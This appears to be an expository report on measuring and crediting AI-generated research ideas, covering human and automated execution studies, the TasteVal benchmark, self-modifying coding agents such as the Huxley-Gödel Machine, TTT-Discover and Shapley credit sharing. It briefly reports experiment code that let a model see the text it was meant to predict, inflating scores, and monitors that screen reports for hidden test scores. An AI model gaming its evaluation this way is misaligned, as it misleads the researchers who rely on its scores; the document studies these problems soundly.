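| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points for the AI ideas and by 0.05 for the human ones. All four scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas.

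Si and colleagues looked for the cause in the reviews. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work, and one wrote that the value of the idea depended entirely on how the experiments turned out. Reviewers of the finished projects could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative, needed too many resources to run, or had not been tested against an important alternative. Some of the AI proposals also included studies with native speakers or other experts, which impressed the proposal reviewers. The researchers who carried out six of the AI ideas replaced these studies with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six projects did not change the conclusions.

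The AI ideas scored 1.17 points higher than the human ideas for effectiveness as proposals and 0.66 points lower after execution, which together make up the 1.83-point difference between the two drops in effectiveness. The lead is statistically significant, but the deficit is not when each idea counts as one observation. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers overrated the AI proposals relative to the human ones, but much weaker evidence that the AI ideas were worse.

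Only a large deficit would have been detectable. With the variances assumed above, the standard error of a difference between 24 and 19 ideas is 0.61, more than half the standard deviation of merit among ideas. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation at two standard errors would take about 128 ideas in each group, or over 25,000 hours of work at 100 hours per project.

Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for the AI ideas the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. A noisy outcome would produce weak correlations even if the reviewers of the proposals were good judges. If the score from one execution has a reliability of 0.25, a reviewer who knew every idea's merit exactly would still reach a correlation of only 0.5 with the scores after execution. A panel whose ratings had a reliability of 0.5, and measured only merit and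 noise, would reach about 0.35. With around 20 ideas per group, chance alone moves a correlation by about 0.2 either way. The reviewers may therefore have had some skill that the study could not detect.

Because each idea had only one executor, the study can compare the merit of groups of ideas but not of single ideas. A generator trained on the 43 scores would learn a good deal about the executors. Another 23 people began the task and did not finish, one because the idea was too vague and the rest for personal reasons. If some of them quit partly because their idea was disappointing, the final groups are less comparable than the groups originally assigned. All of the ideas concerned prompting, which means changing the instructions given to a language model rather than its training. The generator was built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that its successors have far surpassed. Proposals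 from newer models may well be overrated too, since a better writer can also make a weak idea sound better, but these data can't settle that.

### Many designs for one hypothesis

Giving the same idea to several teams shows directly how much the result depends on who tests it. Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests*, asked 15 research teams to independently design studies of the same five psychological hypotheses, on subjects such as moral judgment and negotiation. The organizers then randomly assigned each of more than 15,000 participants to one version of each study.

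For four of the five hypotheses, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Even the narrowest range of estimates for a hypothesis ran from −0.37 to +0.26 standard deviations. A learner that saw only one of these studies could easily have rewarded a hypothesis that another team's study would have led it to drop. The combined results supported two hypotheses and failed to support the other three.

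*Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* attributes practically none of the variation to the teams' skill at designing studies, and a considerable part to the hypotheses. In the terms of the model, e_j was close to zero, and much of the rest came from the particular pairing of a design with a hypothesis. Looking for the best team and trusting its results would therefore not have helped, but averaging over several designs would have.

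This may not hold in fields where execution takes more skill. The teams designed materials, while the organizers recruited participants for everyone, so a team had few chances to spoil an experiment through poor work. A loosely worded hypothesis also leaves more to the person who tests it, so two designs may test slightly different claims. Some of the apparent variation in execution then comes from vagueness in the idea, and the idea's generator deserves part of the blame for it.

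Sometimes two teams publish the same finding at about the same time, as happened with the Higgs mechanism, and later researchers cite the two papers together. Because these twin papers report the same finding, differences in what becomes of it must have other causes. Michaël Bikard used such pairs in *Made in Academia* (2018) and found that inventors were less likely to build on a discovery from a university than on its twin from a company. Matt Marx and David Hsu collected about 20,000 twin papers for *Revisiting the Entrepreneurial Commercialization of Academic Science* (2022). They found that scientists were much more likely to found a company based on their version of a discovery if their former collaborators included highly successful serial entrepreneurs, or if the team spanned several disciplines.

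A generator that received credit for patents or companies would thus be rewarded partly for its location and contacts. Twin discoveries can't show how often a bad test leads researchers to reject a good idea, though, because they can be identified only after both teams succeed.

### An automated executor

Human executors are too slow and expensive for testing thousands of generated ideas. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced them with software in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. A language model reads an idea and writes as many as ten versions of the necessary code changes in parallel. Versions that don't fit the existing program go through two rounds of repair. The first version that fits goes to a cluster of graphics processors (GPUs), which runs the experiment and returns a score.

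The team built two research environments. In the pre-training environment, the generator proposes ways to train a small language model from scratch. The score is the reciprocal of the model's loss after 25 minutes of training, where loss measures how badly the model predicts text. In the post-training environment, the generator proposes ways to improve the mathematical ability of an existing 1.5-billion-parameter model, starting from a program that uses group relative policy optimization. The score is the share of test problems the model solves correctly. An automated executor can inflate scores as well as lower them. During early development, some programs gave the model access to the text it was supposed to predict, so the team locked down the evaluation code.

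The first way of learning from the scores was evolutionary search, which leaves the generator unchanged. In each round, the generator receives earlier ideas that beat the baseline and writes variants that combine their strengths. It also receives a random sample of earlier ideas and writes new ones unlike them. The share of variants grows as the search goes on. Within ten rounds, the best post-training recipe raised accuracy from 48.0 to 69.4 percent, compared with 68.8 percent for the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. The best pre-training recipe cut the time to reach a target loss from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but human specialists had got it down to about 2.1 minutes.

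Feedback clearly helped, as three rounds of search with GPT-5 found better pre-training ideas than generating the same number of ideas without feedback. But only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas over more rounds, while the other two generators soon stopped improving. The 69.4 percent is the highest of about 500 scores, so it probably includes some luck, and careful tuning of numerical settings also contributed a lot to it.

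The second way was reinforcement learning, which did change the generator, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. The model wrote batches of 128 pre-training ideas or 256 post-training ideas. The training method was again group relative policy optimization, and an idea received a reward of 0 if its execution failed.

Average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 in the post-training environment and from 0.194 to 0.246 in the pre-training one, but the highest reward in each batch fluctuated without improving. Meanwhile, the generator converged on two simple pre-training ideas. One was to replace the model's normalization step, which keeps its internal numbers in a manageable range, with an older version. The other was to average the model's weights over the course of training. These two ideas accounted for 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 after 68 rounds.

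### Failed execution or too little exploration?

Two explanations fit this result, and they call for different remedies. Harder ideas may have lost out because the executor couldn't implement them, or the generator may have stopped trying enough different ideas to find a better one.

Direct evidence supports the first. The ideas that the generator thought about longest ran successfully less often than those it thought about least, and its thinking became much shorter over training. Si and colleagues suspect that longer thinking goes with more complicated ideas, which the executor is more likely to get wrong.

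The pre-training rewards show how strong this pressure was. An idea that matched the baseline loss of 3.255 earned 1/3.255, or 0.307. The best idea in the evolutionary search reached a loss of 3.141, which would earn 0.318. That is only 0.011 more than the baseline reward, whereas an idea that failed to run would lose the full 0.307. An idea as good as the best one would have to run successfully more than 96 percent of the time to earn as much, on average, as an idea that always ran and only matched the baseline.

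Fewer failed runs could account for the whole rise in average reward, from 0.194 to 0.246. If every idea that ran had scored 0.307, that rise would mean that the share of ideas that ran grew from 63 to 80 percent. Some ideas run but score badly, so the generator may also have learned to avoid those. Either way, the average could rise this much without any idea beating the baseline.

Failures also obscure good ideas when the training method compares each reward with the rest of the batch. If 63 percent of ideas earn 0.307 and the rest earn 0, the advantage is about +0.76 for an ordinary idea and −1.31 for a failure. One idea as good as the best from the search would get about +0.84, hardly more than the ordinary ones. If all 128 ideas had run and the other 127 had matched the baseline, that idea would have had an advantage of about 11. Real scores vary more, so the true contrast would be smaller,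 but zeros for failed execution still obscure most of the information about merit.

Execution failures can't be the full explanation. In the post-training environment, the gap between an ordinary idea and an excellent one was much wider. An idea that scores 69.4 percent when it runs would need to run only 69 percent of the time to match a safe idea at the baseline of 48 percent, yet the maximum still did not improve. Si and colleagues also note that training on mathematics and programming often narrows a model's range in the same way, even though a checker in those subjects scores the model's own answer and no separate executor is involved.

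Exploration matters because a generator can't be rewarded for an idea it never writes. Suppose a breakthrough makes up one in 1,000 ideas at the start. A batch of 128 then has about a 12 percent chance of containing it. The number of ideas in a batch other than the two favorites fell from 77 at the start to 9 at the end. If the breakthrough's share shrank in the same proportion, the chance would fall to 1.5 percent, even with a perfect executor.

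The success of evolutionary search also seems to point toward exploration. Search keeps a rare good idea however many others fail, and it prompts for ideas unlike the earlier ones. But the comparison with reinforcement learning isn't clean, because the searches used stronger generators.

Si and colleagues briefly tried three remedies: showing the generator its earlier ideas and results, rewarding length, and penalizing ideas that resembled one another. None gave a clear gain in the first rounds, and the researchers stopped the runs early. All three were aimed at variety or depth, and none changed the zero reward for a failed execution. A cleaner experiment would test changes to the treatment of failures and to the averaging of rewards separately. One group of runs would leave out ideas that failed only because of faulty code, treating their outcomes as pending, and another would reward the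 best idea in a batch instead of the average. Leaving out failures has a drawback, since a generator that is never penalized for impractical ideas may produce more of them. Retrying each failed idea with a different executor would help distinguish impractical ideas from poorly executed ones.

Another result from the same work shows why a second executor is useful. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out its own post-training ideas, 84 percent ran to completion, compared with 42 percent when GPT-5 carried out Claude's ideas. In the pre-training environment, the completion rate fell only from 90 to 78 percent. If completed ideas averaged 45 percent accuracy in both cases and incomplete ones earned zero, the average post-training reward would fall from 0.38 to 0.19 with no change in the ideas.

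The simple model leaves out this kind of interaction. GPT-5 may be a weaker programmer in this setup, or Claude may omit details that another copy of Claude fills in correctly. A weaker programmer would lower every generator's scores, but comparisons between generators could still be fair. If a model is best at filling in the gaps in its own descriptions, any generator will score higher when a related model executes its ideas, and rankings based on a single executor will be misleading.

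### One coding agent for models and experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is the most careful attempt so far to hold the executor fixed. The benchmark compares how well models and human experts choose experiments and interpret the results. The model or person being evaluated, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The Researcher never sees the code. One monitoring model rejects descriptions that leave research decisions to the coding agent, and another rejects reports that contain suggestions or hidden test scores.

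The eight tasks cover problems in AI research, including choosing training data and making a model resist harmful prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one high-end GPU. The 24 experts had recently worked at universities or at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They used the same coding agent under the same limits but designed their experiments without AI help. The best expert attempt on each task serves as the baseline.

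The main measure is a compute multiplier, which compares how much GPU time two attempts needed to reach the weaker one's final score. The weaker attempt's entire budget is counted. If the expert used all 40 hours and the model passed the expert's final score after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

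The baseline is demanding because it uses the best of roughly three expert attempts per task, and the best attempt probably reflects some luck as well as skill. The result mostly reflects speed. By final score alone, Opus 5.5 improved on a naive solution by 1.14 times as much as the experts did. The multiplier is also partly indirect, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with Opus 5.0 and then converted the result into expert units.

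Separating the two roles might have handicapped the models, which normally see their own code. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do everything itself. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the coding agent. The separation did no visible harm, but the interval on the ratio of the two multipliers runs from 0.69 to 1.67, so there could still be a fair-sized effect in either direction.

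Giving every researcher the same coding agent removes differences in the agent's skill, but not in how well it works with each researcher. The agent is a Claude model, and it may interpret proposals from a Claude Researcher more accurately than those from GPT-6 Astra or a person. The monitor rejected an average of 5.6 proposals per expert attempt and 0.5 per Opus 5.5 attempt, and three quarters of the experts' rejections were for missing details. Rejected proposals used no GPU time, and the experts got better at writing proposals with practice, so the rejections probably explain little of the gap. Running the benchmark again with another company's coding agent would show how much the ranking depends on the pairing of researcher and agent. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that a different agent could change the multipliers.

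They measured part of the noise by repeating 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds. Even someone who knew the true average result of every experiment would have mispredicted the individual scores by about a fifth of the typical change from one experiment to the next. This error is a lower limit because it leaves out the variation from the coding agent implementing the same description in different ways.

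The best experts accounted for such noise by measuring the spread between identical runs in their first experiment and later ignoring any single-run improvement smaller than that spread. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time. So models can be more efficient than the experts overall and still be worse at deciding whether a result is real. This weakness matters little on tasks with quick and precise scores, but it would matter more in a field where one execution has a reliability of 0.25.

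*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes a way to isolate a single decision. When an agent attempts the same task many times, some attempts are equivalent up to a certain point and then take different directions. Because these attempts match until the fork, their later results can show which direction was better. The evaluation gives a model the situation at the fork, and the model has to pick the direction that turned out better. This is close to the clean comparison that Zhang describes, but the results also depend on how well the agent executes after the fork. If each direction has only one completed attempt, a good choice followed by a blunder will count as a bad choice.

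### The choice of problem

Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. TasteVal measures only the last two, because the organizers choose the problem. A model could be 2.3 times as efficient as the experts at every task it received and still choose problems that aren't worth working on.

Part of choosing a problem is deciding what would count as progress. One experiment touched on this by withholding the scoring method for four tasks and telling the Researcher only that a hidden score existed. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5 also lost more than half of its multiplier. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison with experts is unfair to the models because the experts had the scoring method. Both models usually built their own test. Opus 5.0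 often looked for public data resembling its guess at the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, but results on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly.

The solutions were also unadventurous. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by how much of each was already in the literature. None contained a major new component. Neither did the experts' submissions, of which 72 percent combined known methods, 20 percent tuned a known recipe and 8 percent altered a known component. That may reflect the tasks as much as the people, because improving a clear score in 40 hours on a single GPU doesn't call for invention.

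Tests of the choice of idea mostly rely on opinion. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare pairs of AI safety proposals and discuss their disagreements before settling on scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs, and *TASTE* estimates that human researchers agree with one another on them 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60 percent of the pairs, where guessing would give 50. The standard error of the model's score is about 5 percentage points, so it probably does better than chance but worse than another researcher would.

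Nobody carried out the proposals, so it is unclear how much that gap matters. The reviewers in the 2025 execution study were also experts, and their ratings of proposals were only weakly related to how the projects turned out. A direct test would randomly assign problems chosen by models and by experts to the same pool of executors, then follow the results until other researchers had used or ignored them, which could take decades for problems worth choosing.

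## Partial credit for ideas that lead to later discoveries

An idea can be worth far more through the discoveries other people make with it than through any result of its own. Yoichiro Nambu presumably deserved some of the credit for CERN's 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson, which built on an idea he had in 1960, but it is hard to say how much. Methods that divide credit among the steps of one project don't settle this, because each project draws on many earlier ideas, each of which also contributes to other projects.

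### Rating an agent by its descendants

One way to give an idea partial credit is to rate it by what it leads to. Builders of self-improving coding agents have tried this. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write software, and since the agent is itself software, it can edit a copy of its own code. Repeated edits produce a family tree of agents, and the system must repeatedly choose which one to modify next. Earlier systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), favored agents with high scores on coding tests.

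Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that this is shortsighted, because an agent with a modest score may have excellent descendants. Their system, first released in October 2025, values an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. They define an agent's true value as the expected performance of the best member of its clade when the search ends. "Gödel" in the system's name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel Machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Wang and colleagues prove that a program that knew every agent's true value could make the same choices as a Gödel Machine, assuming among other things that only the final agent matters and that proofs use no resources.

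Nobody knows the true values, so the system estimates them by pooling test results over the whole clade:

$$\text{estimated value} = \frac{\text{tests passed by the clade}}{\text{tests passed} + \text{tests failed by the clade}}$$

Suppose agent X passes 4 of its 10 programming tests and its descendants pass 15 of 30. Agent Y passes 6 of 10, but its descendants pass only 5 of 30. Combining each agent's results with its descendants' gives an estimate of 19/40, or 47.5 percent, for X and 11/40, or 27.5 percent, for Y. The system will therefore usually modify X next, although Y did better on its own tests. The choice is partly random, so a clade (an agent and its descendants) with few test results still has a chance of being explored further.

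Wang and colleagues tested whether an agent's own score is a poor guide to its potential. They looked back over finished searches and compared each method's rating of an agent with the best score that any of its descendants had reached. The two earlier systems' ratings, which rely on the agent's own performance, had correlations of between 0.27 and 0.44 with that best score on two sets of coding tasks. The clade estimate had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63. To avoid circularity, they left out the branch that contained the best descendant when calculating this estimate. An agent's other descendants therefore seem to be a better guide to its potential than its own score.

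These correlations give more weight to ratings based on more tests. When every rating counts equally, the clade estimate's correlation is only slightly higher on one task set (0.51 against 0.44) but much higher on the other (0.87 against 0.36). The search itself may also have produced some of the correlation, because it modifies promising clades more often, and a clade with more members has more chances of containing a very good one. The rival systems also use their own ratings to guide their searches, so it is unclear how much of the gap this explains.

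Starting from an agent that solved 40 percent of a 60-task set, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7 percent, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3 percent and SICA 50 percent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine was modest, at two tasks. Its saving in processor time was larger, with 517 allocated hours compared with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 1,231, but part of this saving comes from running tests and modifications in parallel.

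Later systems have built on the method. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes one that also rates agents by their clades, so it can keep edits that don't immediately raise benchmark scores. But a clade's score covers everything its founder passed on, so it doesn't show which edit helped. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) addresses this with controlled comparisons across tasks and lineages, whereas most earlier agents edited themselves based on a single attempt at one task.

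Credit by descent is slow in science because an idea can't be rated until it has descendants. A coding agent has them within hours, but a "sleeping beauty", a paper recognized only long after publication, would have had a rating near zero for decades.

### The mean or the maximum

The Huxley-Gödel Machine aims at the best descendant but estimates an agent's value with an average. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, use the maximum directly. Their system, TTT-Discover, keeps training a language model on one problem while searching for a solution to it. It stores earlier solutions and repeatedly picks some of them as starting points for new attempts. Each stored solution s gets the score

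$$Q(s) + c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}$$

Here Q(s) is the best result among the solutions that the model produced directly from s, or the result of s itself if the model has not yet started from it. P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher among those stored. T is the number of expansions so far, n(s) is the number of times the model has started from s or any of its descendants, and c sets the weight of exploration. The second term favors high-ranking solutions when the model has rarely started from them or their descendants.

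AlphaZero, the game-playing program whose search rule inspired this one, uses the mean instead of the maximum. The mean suits a board game because the opponent also chooses moves, so a position with one brilliant continuation and nine losing ones is dangerous. Someone looking for a discovery can discard the nine failures, so the maximum is more suitable. If the four solutions derived from X all score 50, while those from Y score 10, 10, 10 and 90, X ranks higher by the mean (50 to 30) and Y ranks higher by the maximum (90 to 50).

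TTT-Discover improved a bound on a problem of Paul Erdős's from 0.380924 to 0.380876 (lower is better). For a GPU programming competition, it wrote a program that ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. Yuksekgonul and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered for the GPU task. By their own timing, the full system's program ran in 1,203 microseconds. The time rose to 2,061 without further training of the model and to 5,274 without reusing earlier solutions, so reusing earlier solutions mattered most.

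None of these runs replaced the maximum in Q(s) with a mean while keeping everything else the same. The closest evidence comes from changing the training objective, which normally gives the best solutions in each batch much more weight than the rest. When the researchers trained for the average result instead, the best program took 1,986 microseconds. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, in which a generator trained on average reward converged on two safe ideas, but a single task is weak evidence for a general rule.

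Noise is the main reason to distrust the maximum score among a seed idea's descendants. Suppose, as in the earlier model of execution, that merit has a variance of 1 among ideas and that execution adds a variance of 3 to each score. Among ten descendants, the best score will be about 3.1 points above average, but the idea behind it will be only about 0.8 points better than average. With 100 descendants, the figures are 5.0 and 1.25. A seed that attracts 100 follow-up projects will then score nearly 2 points higher than one that attracts ten, even if their follow-ups are equally good on average. Fame and funding also attract follow-ups, so using the maximum would partly reward fame and funding.

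TTT-Discover mostly avoids this problem because a computer can measure a running time or check a bound precisely. The Huxley-Gödel Machine can't, because its agents take pass-or-fail tests and a descendant that passed its only test would have a perfect score. It averages test results across the clade instead, but gives more tests to the agents that do well, which weights the average toward the clade's best members.

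Precise measurement doesn't help if the measure is the wrong one. TTT-Discover also found a method for cleaning up data on gene activity in single cells that scored 0.71 on a standard benchmark, while the best existing method scored 0.64. Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT who reviewed the method, warned that gains on such metrics may not bring new biological insight. Always keeping the highest-scoring solution makes this problem worse, because it selects the solution that best exploits a flaw in the measure.

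The choice also depends on whether the benefits of the results add up. Suppose one seed idea leads to a single discovery worth 100 and 99 failures, and another leads to 100 results worth 2 each. If the results are treatments for the same disease, patients need only the best one, so the first seed is worth 100 and the second is worth 2. If they are treatments for different diseases, the benefits add up, so the first seed is still worth 100 but the second is worth 200. Neither sum subtracts the cost of the 99 failures, and taking the maximum always ignores it.

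TTT-Discover passes results back only one generation. If it passed the maximum all the way up the tree, no descendant could outrank the first solution, because an ancestor's family includes the families of all its descendants. The one-generation limit keeps the search focused, but it gives no direct credit to a stepping stone whose benefit comes from its grandchildren, as is usual for a seed idea. TTT-Discover also keeps only the two best solutions from each batch of attempts that start from the same point, so some stepping stones disappear early. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's pooled average suits stepping stones better.

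TTT-Discover also needs results that vary continuously, but scientific verdicts are often only success or failure. In those cases, no partial solution looks better than any other until the first success.

### Sharing the credit for one discovery

Rating by descent gives every ancestor full credit for the same success. If each paper cites 30 others and none of them overlap, a discovery has 27,930 ancestors within three generations. This does no harm when a system only has to pick the most promising agent to modify. But if credit is the reward that a generator maximizes, one success is rewarded thousands of times, and the generator can get more reward from vague ideas that many papers cite than from precise ones.

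A fairer method starts from what each idea contributed. Suppose a discovery worth 1 unit of credit needs idea A, a way to grow a rare type of cell, and either idea B or idea C, two dyes that make the cell's behavior visible. We could ask whether the discovery would have happened without each idea. It would not have happened without A, so A gets 1. Either dye could have replaced the other, so B and C each get 0.

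The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, considers every order in which the ideas could have arrived. Each time, it credits the idea whose arrival makes the discovery possible:

| Order of arrival | Idea that completes the discovery |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

Averaged over the six orders, A gets 2/3 and each dye gets 1/6. For n ideas, the general formula for the share of idea i is

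$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \left[\,v(S_i \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i)\,\right]$$

where S_i is the set of ideas that arrived before i in a given order, and v is the value that a set of ideas can produce. If the discoverers actually used dye B, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit to every ancestor | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Would it have happened without this? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
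| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) calculates the same shares for an organization that can fill a job with either of two applicants, and recommends the Shapley value over asking whether the result would have happened anyway. The more replaceable an idea is, the smaller its share. If any of nine dyes would have worked, A gets 90 percent and each dye gets about 1 percent.

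Multiple discovery is the extreme case of replaceability. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, so removing either one would have changed little, and the "without this" test gives both of them zero credit. The Shapley value gives each of them half. If the four groups that worked out the Higgs mechanism in 1964 and 1965 were full substitutes for one another, it would give each a quarter. The "without this" test works better if it accounts for time. Without the 1964 papers, the idea would still have appeared in 1965, so the groups that published in 1964 could claim credit for making it available about a year earlier.

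This problem also matters for AI generators, because many copies of a model can propose the same idea at once. In the reinforcement learning experiment described earlier, every copy of the two favorite ideas earned its full reward if it ran successfully. Under Shapley sharing, 60 copies of one idea would split its reward, while a rare idea would keep all of its own, which would push the generator toward variety. Si and colleagues briefly tried a penalty for similar ideas with the same aim, but saw no clear gain.

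The "without this" test can also lead to too much credit. In one of Sempere's examples, 20 people can each work alone on something worth 10, for a total of 200, or they can all join a project that is worth 100 and needs all of them. If each expects the others to join, each can claim the whole 100 under the test, so they all choose the joint project, which halves the total. Each person's Shapley share of the joint project is only 5, so they would work alone if they used Shapley values instead.

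However, the Shapley value can mislead someone making a single decision. Once 19 people have committed to the joint project, the last person adds 100 by joining and 10 by working alone, so they should join even though their Shapley share is only 5. The "without this" test is better for choosing the next action when everyone else's choices are fixed. Because Shapley shares always add up to the value of the discovery, they are better for dividing credit afterward, or for rewarding a generator that produces many ideas under the same policy.

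Shapley shares also depend on which ideas are on the list. In the example, dye C gets as much credit as dye B even if the discoverers never used it. That makes sense if C was a valuable backup, but if we count only the ideas that the discoverers used, A and B get half each. A generator could also gain credit by splitting A into two halves that are both necessary. Each half would get 5/12, raising A's combined share from 2/3 to 5/6. Scientists have a similar incentive to spread one finding over several papers.

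A more basic obstacle is that the formula needs the value of every possible combination of ideas. Thirty ideas have about a billion combinations, although sampling some of the orders at random gives a good approximation. It is much harder to find out what any one combination would have led to, because we can observe only what actually happened. Somebody has to guess, for example, whether dye C would have worked.

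### Paying for the first step and the second

Credit also affects what people do next. Scotchmer (1991), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, pointed out that economists had mostly studied patents as if each invention stood alone, ignoring how early innovators help later ones. A research tool may have no market of its own, with all its value in the products it makes possible. Unless its inventor gets a claim on the profits from those products, nobody has a commercial reason to invent it.

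Rewarding both innovators is difficult because they draw on the same profits. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, explain that giving more to the first inventor weakens the second one's incentive, and the reverse. Suppose a finished product will earn 100. The seed idea costs 60 to develop and the follow-up costs 30, so the whole sequence is worth doing. A split of 65 to 35 covers both costs. For another product with these costs reversed, the same split fails because the second innovator would lose 25. No fixed percentage works for both products, even though the total cost of each is 90.

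Fully motivating both innovators would take 170, but only 100 is available. Once the seed idea exists, the follow-up is worth doing at any cost below 100, so the second innovator must receive all 100 to make the right choice in every case. The seed is worth developing at any cost below 70, the amount left after the follow-up's cost of 30, so the first innovator must receive 70.

Bargaining doesn't fully solve this. By the time the two innovators negotiate, the first has usually spent the 60. If they split the remaining gain of 70 equally, the first gets 35 and loses 25 overall, and an innovator who foresees this won't start. Green and Scotchmer (1995), in *On the Division of Profit in Sequential Innovation*, found that the first innovator generally can't be given all the profit. They concluded that patents have to last longer than if one firm did all the work. In the example, a longer patent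 would have to raise the profit from 100 to 150 for half of the remaining gain to cover the first innovator's costs, and customers would pay the difference.

Giving early innovators stronger rights can also backfire. James Watt refused to license his steam engine patents to people who wanted to improve the design, and many delayed inventions appeared when the patents expired in 1800. Gallini and Scotchmer also cite a model by Vincenzo Denicolò in which shifting profit toward the first stage of innovation causes a wasteful race in that stage and too little investment in the second. They think strong rights for early innovators may work well if the parties can agree on licenses before the later work begins, but they consider the question open. Such agreements often fail in biomedicine, where a researcher may need licenses from many patent holders.

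A developer who trains an AI generator is less constrained, because a reward is only a number and doesn't come out of anyone's profits. The developer could give the seed idea and the follow-up the full 1 each. But if one generator produced the whole chain, it would earn 10 for a discovery that took ten steps and 1 for an equally good discovery that took one, so it would learn to add unnecessary steps. The total reward therefore still has to match the value of the discovery. Universities and funding agencies have a real budget too, since they can't spend the money they grant for basic research on applying it.

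### Credit for ideas that fail

A seed idea can be useful even when it is wrong. The failed search for the planet Vulcan ruled out the most natural explanation for the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but a rule that gives no credit to refuted ideas would give none to the Vulcan hypothesis.

One alternative is to reward the information that a test provides. If a test settles a question completely, the information in its verdict, measured in bits, is

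$$-\log_2 p$$

where p is the probability that people gave to that verdict beforehand. Refuting an idea that everyone thought 90 percent likely yields 3.3 bits. Refuting one that had a 5 percent chance yields only 0.07 bits. A generator therefore can't collect much reward by proposing absurd ideas and having them refuted.

When a test doesn't settle the question, the information it yields depends on how much it changes belief in the idea. In the earlier numerical example, a failure that nobody audits yields about 0.05 bits, while a failure in a test known to be adequate yields about 0.20 bits. Crediting informative failures makes sense because it rewards careful execution even when the idea turns out to be wrong.

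The number of bits of information a test yields is a poor measure of its importance. A decisive test yields 1 bit on average for an idea with even odds of being true, and about 0.29 bits for one with a 5 percent chance. A hypothesis generator that maximizes expected information will favor questions on which opinion is evenly divided, whether or not anyone needs the answer. Counting bits only for questions that somebody has already judged important would help. Counting the money and time the answer saves would be better still, but that requires estimating what other people would have done without it.

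Hindsight relabeling is another way to learn from failure. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2017 for robots that rarely reach their goals. Suppose a robot arm tries to push a puck to one spot and the puck slides to another. The learner stores the attempt twice, once as a failure to reach the intended spot and once as a success at reaching the spot where the puck stopped, so every attempt gives it a success to learn from. After enough attempts, the robot can push the puck to many places, including the original target. In chemistry, the same method would record a failed synthesis of one compound as a successful synthesis of the compound it produced instead.

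Relabeling is safe for the robot because the goal is one of the inputs to the policy. The robot learns how to push the puck to the second spot without learning that the spot was worth reaching. Relabeling would also be useful to an executor, since knowing how to make an unwanted compound may help it make a wanted one. It is dangerous as a reward for a generator, because every outcome meets the goal of producing that outcome, so every idea would get full credit.

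Relabeling a failed result as a new discovery also invites false positives. If a drug misses its main goal and the researchers then check 20 other possible benefits, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64 percent, assuming the checks are independent. A reasonable safeguard is to treat the relabeled result as a new idea that still needs testing. The original idea then earns partial credit if a fresh test confirms the new one.

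### Records of descent

All of these rules require a record of which ideas led to which, and citations are the largest one available. Weber traced biomedical papers forward to studies of humans alone and also counted the citation generations between them. A paper is one generation away if a human study cites it directly, and two if the human study cites something that cites the paper. Among papers that reached a human study, those about cells and molecules alone were 3.1 generations away on average, and those about animals alone were 2.5. The cell and molecule papers nevertheless reached human studies sooner, so the number of generations is a poor substitute for time.

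Knowledge usually passed between papers of the same or similar types. Of all the citations, 54 percent linked papers of the same type, 36 percent linked neighboring types, such as a human study and a study of both humans and animals, and only 10 percent linked types that were further apart. A rule that rewarded only papers that clinical studies cite directly would therefore miss most of the basic research behind those studies.

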